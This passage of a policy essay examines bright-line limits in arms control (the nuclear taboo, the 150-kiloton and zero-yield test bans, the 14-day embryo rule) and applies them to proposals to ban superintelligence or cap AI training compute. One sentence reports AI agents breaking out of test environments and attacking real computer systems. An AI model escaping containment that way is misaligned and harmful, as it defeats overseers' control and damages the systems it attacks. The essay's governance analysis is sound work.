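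The line against using nuclear weapons grew stronger with time. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson spoke of "19 peril-filled years" in which no nation had used them, as if each year made it worse to be the first. But a government can deliberately weaken such a line. During the siege of the French at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Dulles and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered atomic bombing partly because it would make such weapons more acceptable afterwards. In *The Strategy of Conflict* Schelling suggested how a government could weaken the line gradually, for instance by using nuclear explosives to move earth on building projects in poor countries.

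He also thought the limit could hardly survive a single use of the weapons, because neither side could rely on it in the next war. By 2005 he was less sure. A second use might have horrified people so much that the taboo grew stronger, or it might have made the weapons look like useful military tools. Nobody knows which would have happened, so a state choosing a bright line has to accept that one exception could end it.

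### A number: 150 kilotons

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited the size of underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the explosive force of the Hiroshima bomb.

Accounts differ on how they reached this number. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, President Richard Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Henry Kissinger raised the figure overnight because the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least 150. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), by the Soviet negotiator Timerbaev, repeats a story that a former colleague of Kissinger's told guests at an embassy reception ten years later. He said the American military wanted 600, Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister settled on 200, and Nixon then asked for 150.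 The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the American record of the summit talks, confirms only that the United States proposed 150 and a single threshold. Leonid Brezhnev, who would have preferred a complete ban, accepted and called it a big concession.

No one claimed in any of these versions that tests became dangerous at 150 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine think the number suited the American weapons programme and removed a possible Soviet advantage, since large explosions in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas while the Soviet Union had an isolated Arctic site. The treaty also let both countries test at any size until spring 1976, and the United States used the time to test new warheads at two to seven times the coming limit.

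The choice of a single threshold was better reasoned than the choice of its level. The Soviet weapons ministries wanted yearly quotas by explosive yield, with one or two tests above a megaton (1,000 kilotons), three or four at 500 kilotons, and so on down. Timerbaev recalls two objections within his own delegation. Such a complex scheme would need very strict monitoring, which Moscow would not accept, and a treaty that allowed a one-megaton explosion would be hard to justify to the world. These objections correspond to the second and third tests for the target of a training cap, monitoring and public defence, and they led the Soviet side to drop its preferred option.

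Seismometers around the world could easily detect a 150-kiloton explosion. Measuring its force was much harder. Analysts recorded the seismic magnitude M and converted it into the yield q with a formula drawn from past explosions:

M = A + B log q + bias correction

A and B are constants, and the bias correction accounts for the rock beneath each test site. Hot rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan carries them well, so the same bomb looked bigger in Kazakhstan. American scientists already had a warning of this from 1965, when the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

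A limit set in the unit that instruments measure is simpler to check, but it isn't necessarily equal for both sides. DoD and AEC (1974), a position paper by the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, suggests a limit of seismic magnitude 5.8 and an annual quota of five tests. This would have avoided the conversion, since inspectors could have compared readings directly with the limit. But because of the difference in rock, the same magnitude would have allowed the United States larger explosions than the Soviet Union.

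Negotiators in 1974 thought the seismic method was accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95% of readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Even with no bias, a legal 140-kiloton test would then read above 150 about four times in ten. The treaty's protocol was meant to reduce the error by having each side disclose the true yields of two past explosions for each distinct test area. The United States did not ratify the treaty, so the exchange did not take place until 1988.

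The US Air Force office that monitored Soviet tests reported yields well above 150 kilotons. In 1977 its scientific panel agreed that a bias correction was needed, but recommended one about half as large as the data suggested, so as not to underestimate Soviet tests. From 1981 the American government repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) blamed the accusations on a failure to allow properly for geology. By contrast, the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) argued that the Carter administration had introduced the correction to avoid challenging the Soviet Union, and that the correction alone had made tests once estimated at 300 kilotons appear legal.

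The evidence favours Evernden and Marsh. Van der Vink and Paine report that, with the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still measure above the limit, but all fall within the scatter expected from tests at or below 150 kilotons. (Paine worked for an environmental group, and both men thought that officials had exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete test ban.) They also point out that a country could not count on a "factor of two" uncertainty to hide a 300-kiloton test. Such a test had only about a 1 in 40 chance of a reading of 150 or less, and an equal chance of one above 600. In a common misreading of the phrase, witnesses had told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300, as though a cheat could use the whole range.

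The Reagan administration preferred to measure yields on site, by placing a cable in a hole near the bomb and recording how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. In 1988 Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch the method used on an American test. It measured a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, which appeared to violate the treaty, although the terms allowed one or two slight, accidental excesses a year. According to the Soviet news agency TASS, the seismic instruments that the Americans had called unreliable measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the success of these joint experiments led to ratification in December 1990.

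The 150-kiloton limit is awkward for a strong version of Schelling's argument. It was a number on a smooth scale, yet both countries appear to have kept to it for 14 years without ratifying it, through about 500 tests. But his claim concerned limits that enemies reach with little or no negotiation, and here the two sides had negotiated the figure and written it into a treaty. They also had little to gain from larger tests, having just finished them. The limit kept tests small but didn't settle arguments about compliance, because anyone who distrusted Moscow could point to a reading above 150 kilotons.

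### From a few pounds of TNT to zero

Negotiations for a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty began in Geneva in 1994, and for a while the nuclear powers seemed likely to choose another numerical limit. All the countries taking part agreed that the treaty should contain no yield threshold, according to Arnett, who reviewed that year's talks for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. But they disagreed on whether it should allow hydronuclear experiments, which release very little nuclear energy. Allowing them would require a limit on the energy released, which would itself be a yield threshold.

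The five recognised nuclear powers discussed this in private. The United States proposed a limit of four pounds (1.8 kilograms) of TNT, about one 80-millionth of the 1974 limit. Russia and France wanted limits between 10 and 200 tons, according to ADST (2016), an oral history of American diplomacy. Britain and France at first also wanted occasional full tests, perhaps one every 5 or 10 years, to check whether old weapons were safe, according to *Unfinished Business*, a history from the United Nations disarmament research institute (UNIDIR).

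Each number favoured the country that proposed it. The Acronym Institute, which followed the talks closely, reports that other countries were generally unhappy with the American figure because they believed American scientists could learn a good deal about weapon design from explosions that small. A less advanced laboratory would learn less from the same experiment. Any equal limit above zero would therefore have unequal effects, and the countries that were behind could reasonably ask for a higher one.

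Zero yield became the favoured limit for a nuclear test ban in the summer of 1995. France had announced a new series of tests in the Pacific, and tried to soften the worldwide anger by supporting a complete ban afterwards. Both the anger and the French support persuaded President Bill Clinton that a true zero was the wiser choice, and the White House announced his decision on 11 August in *President Announces Decision To Seek “Zero Yield” Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995). The Acronym Institute notes that it was unclear whether France had meant exactly zero or only a very small yield, but retreating would have looked foolish, so France confirmed zero on 16 August. Britain followed in September. In October Clinton said, with Boris Yeltsin beside him, that both supported zero, though Russia itself had not yet endorsed it.

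Once one nuclear power had publicly come down to zero, another could hardly explain why it needed ten tons. This is Schelling's argument about where concessions stop, with the added pressure of public opinion. Zero also hurt the weapons laboratories politically, which the earlier compromise was meant to avoid. UNIDIR suggests that the nuclear powers might have won a treaty with a very low threshold if they had moved faster, since other countries were less willing to accept one after 1994.

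The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty uses Australia's wording, which forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Negotiators rejected broader proposals with less clear boundaries. Germany and Sweden wanted to ban preparations for a test as well, but the nuclear powers and Australia objected that preparations would be hard to tell from legitimate activity and costly to check. Indonesia wanted to ban computer simulation of tests.

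A limit of zero is easy to state, but in one respect it is harder to check than a limit of 150 kilotons. Under the 1974 treaty, everyone knew that an explosion had happened and argued about its size. Under a complete ban, the question is whether a very small explosion happened at all, and every monitoring network can miss explosions below some size. The treaty banning all tests added detectors for radioactive particles and for sound in the air and oceans to the seismometers, so the network can detect smaller explosions, but it can still miss the smallest ones.

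The treaty also does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States reads it as banning any experiment that sets off a self-sustaining chain reaction, however weak, and allowing experiments that stay just short of one. In May 2019 Robert Ashley, the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said Russia was probably not keeping to this zero-yield standard. Russia denied it, and in November 2023 withdrew its ratification of the treaty. In October 2025 Trump called for American nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, and his energy secretary then said the plan involved no nuclear explosions. The treaty has still not entered into force. But no nuclear power that signed it openly claims a right to small explosions. They dispute whether a rival is secretly carrying them out, and a country that wanted to resume testing openly would have to announce that it was abandoning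 the limit.

### Fourteen days

The limit on keeping human embryos alive in the laboratory combines a difference of kind with a number. In 1984 a British government committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that no one should grow an embryo for research beyond 14 days after fertilisation, and Parliament wrote this limit into law in 1990. Other countries adopted the same limit.

The committee chose fourteen days partly because a band of cells called the primitive streak appears at about that time and marks out the future axis of the body. Until then an embryo can still split into twins, so the streak is the earliest sign that it will become one individual. People who believed an embryo had full moral status from fertilisation rejected this reasoning, and some scientists would have preferred a later stage. Fourteen days was a compromise between them that could be tied to an observable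 event.

The British statute forbids keeping an embryo after the primitive streak has appeared, and treats the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days. Lawmakers justified the limit by a difference in kind, the appearance of the streak. But the regulator who licenses and inspects each laboratory needs only the date in the record book to check compliance, and doesn't have to argue about what is visible under a microscope.

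For about 25 years the 14-day rule did not restrict researchers in practice, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long in the lab. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York reached 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the limit. Pressure to change the rule grew once it began to restrict research. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed research beyond 14 days from its list of forbidden work. It asked for public discussion and case-by-case review, and did not suggest a new limit. In 2024 Britain's regulator recommended a 28-day limit, though only Parliament could change the law.

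Embryo-like structures that scientists now grow from stem cells have also strained the 14-day limit. They have no moment of fertilisation from which to count the days, although some come to resemble 14-day-old embryos. Counting days since fertilisation therefore no longer covers everything the limit was meant to prevent.

A rule that forbids only what nobody can do will look very stable. A training cap set above the largest run to date would start out this way, so states' compliance in its early years would be little evidence of whether they would keep to it later.

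### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The limits above were not set at a known danger point, and a cap on AI training could not be either, because nobody can say how much training would be too much. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied how this kind of ignorance affected groups of ten people who had to avoid a shared catastrophe.

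Each player had ten chips that cost €0.10 each to contribute and ten that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group's total fell short of a danger point, every player lost €15. Players could propose a group target and pledge a contribution, but neither was binding.

Suppose everyone knows that the danger point is 150 chips. If each player contributes 15 (all the cheap ones and five expensive ones), each pays €6, gets back €7.50 and avoids the loss. A player who then holds back one expensive chip saves €1 but brings the €15 loss on everyone, including himself, so nobody gains by cheating. But contributing nothing is also an equilibrium, because no single player can reach 150 if nobody else contributes. The players need to expect the same thing of each other, and 15 chips each is an obvious focal point.

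In another version, the players knew only that the danger point lay somewhere between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. A player who held back one expensive chip raised the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, which cost him €0.15 on average, and he also lost his €0.05 return. He saved €1 and gave up €0.20, so he gained €0.80 by cheating, even though the group as a whole lost. The catastrophe was the same as before, but no player could expect his own chip to decide whether it happened.

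The results matched this reasoning. Groups that knew the danger point almost always avoided it, and uncertainty about the size of the loss (from €10 to €20) made little difference. When the danger point was uncertain, cooperation collapsed, although players could still agree on a target.

Their *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014) varied how wide the uncertain range was. With the payoffs above, cheating stops being profitable when the range is narrower than about 16 chips, because €15 divided by 16 is roughly the €0.95 that a player saves after losing his own €0.05. Groups on the narrow side of such a dividing line often escaped the catastrophe, while those on the wide side almost never did. A modest improvement in knowledge that leaves the range wide would therefore change little. These were small groups playing for small sums, with equal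 stakes and no way to punish each other, so the numbers don't transfer to governments, though the incentive probably does.

An agreed line can serve in place of a known danger point if the parties themselves penalize crossing it. In the game with the wide range, a fine of €1 for every chip a player withheld would make cheating unprofitable, wherever the true danger point lay. Someone would have to count the chips, and the players would have to believe they would be fined. Agreeing on a target was not enough by itself, which suggests that announcing a cap would not be enough either.

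The nuclear taboo has worked this way. The first use of a small nuclear weapon might do less damage than a conventional raid, but governments expect it to end a restraint they all value, and that expectation deters them as a fine would. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests shows that a rather arbitrary number can also work when states can detect every explosion and have little reason to exceed the limit. States training AI models would have much stronger reasons to exceed a cap. If they could measure each other's training compute only to within a factor of two, as American analysts measured Soviet bombs, a state running at 93% of the cap would appear to be over it about four times in ten.

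## Forbidding superintelligence

A total ban avoids disputes over whether a measurement was slightly above or below a limit. One widely signed proposal asks governments to forbid superintelligence outright, as test-ban negotiators eventually forbade nuclear explosions of any size. A ban on superintelligence would be harder to define, though, because nobody has yet seen one.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

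In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published its thirty-word *Statement on Superintelligence* and invited people to sign it. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

More than 2,000 people had signed the Statement by launch day, according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. The count on its page later passed 71,000, including 5,000 signatures that the campaign group Ekō collected for the same petition.

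Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names signatories including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and an adviser to the Pope. Another is Mark Beall, the American whose Beijing counterpart told him that nuclear coordination had ended badly for the Soviet Union. The signatories are unusually varied, but the bargain that matters is with Beijing, and Hardin names nobody from China.

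The institute said it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts oppose a rush to superintelligence. Game theorists use that phrase for something that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. Strangers hoping to meet at Grand Central need much the same thing, so the institute was in effect trying to create a focal point.

The idea of forbidding superintelligence has had some success with politicians. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence in Britain and oblige the country to seek an international ban, according to Andrea Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a similar bill in the United States. Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that is lobbying Congress with its own draft. A left–right coalition repeated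 the Statement's two conditions in a list of principles, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). In October, Team Human, a campaign fronted by popular YouTube creators, linked to the Statement from its petition, according to Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube* (2026).

But the signatories don't all want the same thing. Bengio, in Hardin's account, talks about what scientists must work out "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry calls it "a frontier too far". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and merely requires adequate safety measures. All three could sign because the text doesn't specify which scientists would have to agree, how anyone would measure public support, or whether the Chinese public counts, all of which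 a treaty would have to settle.

### What the word covers

The preamble to the Statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin's announcement for the same institute uses "most cognitive tasks", which is a much lower bar and hard to apply, because the answer depends on how the tasks are listed. Suppose a model beats every human at mathematics, programming and breaking into computers, and at nothing else. On a list of ten kinds of mental work, it wins 3 out of 10. If somebody splits mathematics into eight branches, the list grows to 17 items and the same model wins 10 of them, which is "most".

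Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told AFP that superintelligence "by definition, can replace every human job", according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. Plumbing and nursing involve physical work, so a system that can only reason might not meet his definition, however well it reasons.

Miotti defines superintelligence as swarms of autonomous AI systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. If governments combined this definition with the Statement, the ban would be permanent, since nobody could "controllably" build something that is uncontrollable by definition. A permanent ban may suit Miotti, but Bengio doesn't seem to have one in mind.

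The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction, has drafted a full treaty. The draft, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), defines superintelligence as AI so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The paper's introduction uses the more familiar idea of AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty definition fits the reason for a ban better than the others do, because it excludes a highly intelligent system that couldn't hurt many people. But inspectors can't test whether an AI meets it. The answer also depends on the state of the world, since an AI that could wipe people out with an engineered virus today might fail once governments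 had better vaccines and filters.

### Why rivals might settle on it

Schelling predicted that people trying to match a stranger's limit on nuclear weapons would do best to write something simple and absolute. "No superintelligence" is both, and it refers directly to what people fear. A leader defending a limit in FLOP has to explain why training with that much computation is dangerous, but most people can see why they might not want to share the world with something that outperforms them at everything.

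Neither the United States nor China would have to switch anything off. Miotti does not want to restrict AI for defence, science or economic competition. In the earlier bargaining model, his ban is a common ceiling set above both countries' current levels, so China would not be accepting permanent second place. The United States would probably be more reluctant to agree.

A government's reluctance to forbid superintelligence depends on how soon it expects superintelligence to arrive. It gives up little by renouncing something that might arrive in 2060. But in November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that what people do over the next year will matter greatly, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. An American negotiator who believes Wang would be giving up a prize that American companies expect to win soon.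 The negotiator might also fear superintelligence more, and it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

A focal point also has to be unique, and several other phrases compete with superintelligence. In September 2026 a group of heads of state issued a joint statement titled "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, responded for the Future of Life Institute by urging limits on "recursive self improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI. So within a year of launching the Statement, the institute was also pressing for a different target. By early October, 1,386 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking Washington to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI. Diario TI points out that this is a different demand from a conditional ban, and Miotti thinks slowing down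 does nothing about the threat. People who broadly share the same fear have therefore not converged on one target, even though they can talk to each other freely.

### Hard cases

Superintelligence works fairly well as a bright line in one respect, because if AI ever outperforms its makers at everything, including building AI, it is hard to think of a point shortly afterwards where anyone would expect progress to halt. The difficulty is telling when AI has crossed the line. The table applies four of the definitions to systems that somebody might plausibly build.

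| System | Beats all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | Can replace every human job | Can outcompete humanity, and nobody can control it | Could plan and carry out humanity's destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats every expert at mathematics and at breaking into computers, mediocre elsewhere | No | No | Depends on whether its operators can stop it | Unclear |
| A million copies of a model that works like a competent professional | Not one by one; unclear as a group | No, but many desk jobs | Possibly | Possibly |
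| Beats everyone at everything, but runs on a sealed computer | Yes | Only if connected to the world | No, while the seal holds | Could plan it, but perhaps not carry it out |

No row of the table has the same answer in every column, and the first system may exist soon. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with the company's AI model, Claude. Common Dreams reported the claim as unverified. Even if the proof is right, a person was involved, and it would be little evidence of how well Claude negotiates a contract or runs a hospital. AI agents have also broken out of test environments and attacked real computer systems. A government that wanted to stop its rival could cite achievements like these and say the line had been crossed. The rival could reply, just as truthfully, that its system still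 makes elementary mistakes in other kinds of work.

Defining superintelligence by counting the tasks at which AI outperforms people allows a slide like the one from 100 units to 108 to 116. AI systems have tended to overtake people at one task after another, so such a definition sets a threshold on a smooth scale, even though "superintelligence" sounds like a difference of kind. No single newly mastered task would be an obvious reason to break off an agreement. MIRI's definition avoids counting tasks, but it relies on a judgement that nobody could safely confirm.

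### Knowing too late

Seismometers around the world detect a nuclear test within minutes, and other countries can still respond. Building a superintelligence might produce no such signal. Its developers could be the first to know, or could misjudge what they had built. If those who fear superintelligence most are right, a government that found out afterwards could do nothing. Schelling's explanation of why limits hold depends on how the other side would respond to a breach, but a threat to respond deters nobody if the first breach makes a response impossible. Such a threat also would not stop a laboratory from crossing the line by accident.

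So the ban has to act on some earlier sign. Scher and colleagues would rather limit AI by what the trained system can do, but they write that nobody can confidently predict this before training. Their draft instead relies on substitutes that inspectors can check, chiefly limits on training compute, together with restrictions on research.

The proposed treaty still names superintelligence in its opening article. Each party undertakes not to develop it "by any means", or to permit activities that "materially advance" towards it. Under the treaty's definitions, if a developer exceeds the limits without authorisation, the parties must assume that it is trying to create superintelligence. Nobody has to prove what the developer intended or argue about what its system can do. British embryo law uses the same device when it treats the primitive streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days.

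Even if inspectors only count chips and operations, a treaty has reasons to mention superintelligence. One is that the limits will miss things. A developer might find a method that gets dangerously far with a small training run, and a general ban on pursuing superintelligence would forbid that even though no limit did. Another is that international law requires states to interpret a treaty in the light of its object and purpose, so a stated aim gives them some guidance in new cases. Scher and colleagues cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for banning a dangerous technology in advance. The protocol forbids lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, and they note that it would not cover one that somebody made by accident. They therefore use broader wording, which covers activities that advance towards superintelligence.

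I think the reply answers the claim that a ban is meaningless, but it has two weaknesses. First, the assumption about intent works only when someone has broken a limit. If Washington accused Beijing of approaching superintelligence while Beijing was within every limit, they would again be arguing about the definition. The second weakness is political. The draft's preamble has governments declare themselves alarmed that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people". Scher and colleagues observe that states could support a halt for other reasons, such as unemployment or the misuse of AI by criminals. Such a state might accept every limit in the treaty but object to that sentence. A plainer statement of the aim would keep most of the benefit.

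### Two names for one technology

Since the Statement appeared, "superintelligence" has acquired another meaning, as Trump's replacement for the term "artificial intelligence". He dislikes the older term because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake", and says that all US documents will use "super intelligence" instead. The White House said that he and Xi had agreed on the new term at their September summit, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

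Chinese documents don't support this. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "artificial intelligence" and "AI" throughout, as does the Chinese commerce ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. When asked about the name, China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording" and that everyone could "seek consensus" as the technology develops. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim that Xi seemed to like the term.

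The new usage has already reached the title of a US agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, lists the companies' four commitments, which are to monitor their models during training and use, set up an internal team to oversee the monitoring, pay for outside assessments, and have an independent committee of the board receive the results. The commitments are voluntary and have no formal means of enforcement, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The Center for AI Safety thinks they go little further than what leading companies had already promised. Perhaps more interesting, the signatories agreed to hold regular meetings on safety standards, which might have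 raised antitrust problems without the accord.

Those commitments don't forbid building superintelligence in the older sense. If "super intelligence" means AI, every chatbot counts, and a ban would cover the whole industry. American officials could hardly propose that when their president has promised not to "stifle" the technology. They also couldn't accuse China of crossing the line, because by their own definition everyone crossed it years ago.

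Treaty drafters can get round Trump's use of "superintelligence" to mean AI by defining their terms, and his successors may drop it. The usage mainly damages the word's value as a focal point, which came from everyone understanding it without a definition. When Common Dreams reported Wang's warning, it had to explain that he didn't mean Trump's word for AI. Campaigners can say "artificial superintelligence", as Scher and colleagues do, but then only the word "artificial", which Trump wants to abolish, separates the forbidden technology from the permitted one in American official language. Beijing's texts still use the ordinary term for AI, so "superintelligence" can keep its narrower meaning in Chinese.

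### Constructive ambiguity

Diplomats often agree on words that each side can read in its own way, a practice known as constructive ambiguity and usually associated with Henry Kissinger. Washington and Beijing have long used it. In the English text of the 1979 communiqué that established diplomatic relations, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it. The Chinese text uses *chengren*, which is closer to "recognises". American officials told the Senate that they considered themselves bound by the English text. Beijing's phrase "respects the US side's wording" is a similar formula with the roles reversed.

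Ambiguity of this sort helps when both sides want to begin something and neither has to act on the disputed word immediately. Officials can attend the same meeting while calling it by different names and even disagreeing about its purpose. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, insisted that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, a Chinese spokesman called the same dialogue "an important pathway for global AI for good and for all" and asked for the United Nations to have a central role. The two governments might not have met if they had insisted on agreeing on the dialogue's purpose first.

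Disputes over unclear wording start when somebody has to apply it to a case. In 1967 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted a resolution calling on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French text, *des territoires occupés*, can mean all the occupied territories, and governments have argued ever since about how much land the resolution covers. The test-ban treaty doesn't define "nuclear explosion", which led to a similar argument about very small tests.

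The channel for incidents falls somewhere between a meeting and a rule. If an ordinary commercial AI agent in one country broke into a hospital network in the other, an official reading "AI incident" would probably call. An official who took "SI incident" in its older sense might decide that the agent was not nearly capable enough to qualify. A sentence in the channel's operating instructions would fix this if somebody wrote it before the first incident.

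Far more would depend on the meaning of "superintelligence" if a treaty banned it. Each government would have reason to interpret the word narrowly for its own projects and broadly for other countries' projects. The disagreement would become most serious when one of them was close to building superintelligence, which is also when there would be the least time to resolve it. Vague wording could still help in a preamble, where a state worried about extinction and a state worried about cyberattacks might both accept a promise not to build AI beyond human control. But in the article that defines violations, the same wording would let each side sign while believing it had agreed to something different.

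## A limit on training compute

MIRI's draft treaty would forbid superintelligence, but its inspectors would count chips and operations. The parties could instead drop the difficult term "superintelligence" and agree only on a compute limit, which would make compute the target of the cap as well as the quantity measured.

### Why size is an obvious candidate

Two governments can write a limit on training compute into a treaty without agreeing on what counts as intelligence. They can also apply the limit before training starts, because a developer has to know roughly how much compute a run will use in order to reserve the chips and pay for the electricity, whereas nobody knows what the model can do until it exists. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk based on the MIRI work, compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. Setting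 a cap on compute is like deciding where to brake without being able to see the edge.

The arithmetic also needs equipment that very few firms can make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) list the bottlenecks in *How to Catch a GPU*, a review of ways to enforce AI treaties: TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory used with them, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Scher guesses that about three factories produce all the processors that matter, so inspectors could in principle log every chip that leaves them. Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Software crosses borders easily and costs almost nothing to copy.

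The suggestion that size might be AI's Schelling point (another name for a focal point) dates back to at least 2022. In *AI coöperation is more possible than you think*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous 423175 (2022) started from Schelling's lecture on nuclear restraint and looked for a question that an outsider could ask about any AI model, just as one can ask whether a weapon is nuclear. The obvious candidate was "Big", though the post gives no number. All the models that had astonished people were big, and someone without expertise or access to a model can still ask how big it is and learn something from a truthful answer.

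A weapon either releases nuclear energy or it doesn't, so "none" is a clear limit, and that clarity mattered a great deal to Schelling. A ban on big models has to specify an amount of training compute, because a limit of zero would rule out even the small program that sorts photographs on a phone.

### The numbers on offer

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for enforcing international limits on AI. Four of them set a limit on total training compute, above which training would be illegal. The other four deal with verification and leave the number open. They are by Akash Wasil and co-authors, Ben Harack and co-authors, Mauricio Baker and co-authors, and Scher and Lisa Thiergart. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), one of the four that set a limit, calls for governments to build a "pause button" for large training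 runs. The table also includes an older draft treaty that the review does not cover, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023).

| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 treaty | 10^24 | 10^21 | None in FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^24 | 10^22 | 10^23 for further training of existing models |
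| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25 | None | None |
| Miotti's 2025 plan, *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | No data centre faster than 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25 | No data centre faster than 10^20 FLOP per second |
| Four papers on verification | None | None | None |

The review's figures for MIRI's draft match the treaty text, but it states the pause button figure more firmly than the proposal does. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny rather than a ban. Koopmanschap worked on both the review and the proposal, so the review may record what the team had in mind. Both 10^27 figures are as Koopmanschap and Barten report them.

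Every limit on total compute in the table is a whole power of ten. Nobody proposed 4 × 10^24, although that is about what DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, took to train, and a limit just above or below an existing model would have had some logic. So powers of ten attract people, much as the upper left corner of the grid attracted Schelling's respondents. They narrow the choice to a handful of numbers but don't single one out, just as houses don't single out a meeting place on a Schelling map that has several. Of the four proposals for a ban in the review, only two have the same limit. The proposals come from people who mostly share the same fear and have read one another's work, whereas Washington and Beijing would start much further apart.

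Miotti's proposed limit rose a thousandfold in two years, from 10^24 to 10^27. Proposed limits vary because they depend on what the cap is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues want to stop well short of danger, and by mid-2025 their ban would already have covered between 50 and 100 existing models. Aguirre's proposal and Miotti's later one would ban only the largest runs and license smaller ones from 10^25 upwards. Governments that don't first decide what the cap should prevent will have to do so when they negotiate the number.

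Whether a limit is a round number also depends on the unit. Ten to the 25th FLOP is about 2.8 million hours on an H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick, and 2.8 million is not a natural stopping place. "10^24 FLOP" also has different meanings in the two drafts that use it. Miotti's 2023 treaty counts 32-bit operations. Scher and colleagues use the 16-bit equivalent or the number of operations actually performed, whichever is higher. If two 16-bit operations count as one 32-bit operation, Miotti's limit allows twice as much training as theirs.

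*Schelling points in the AGI policy space*, an essay on which AI policies can attract wide support, argues that "Shut it all down" is a Schelling point because it leaves nothing to adjust, whereas anyone can ask why a limit in FLOP isn't ten times higher or lower. The essay allows that a particular number might become a Schelling point in its own right. Numbers can gain that status through use. Fourteen days was one of several defensible limits on embryo research in 1984, and it became the accepted limit within a decade or two.

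### Numbers already in law

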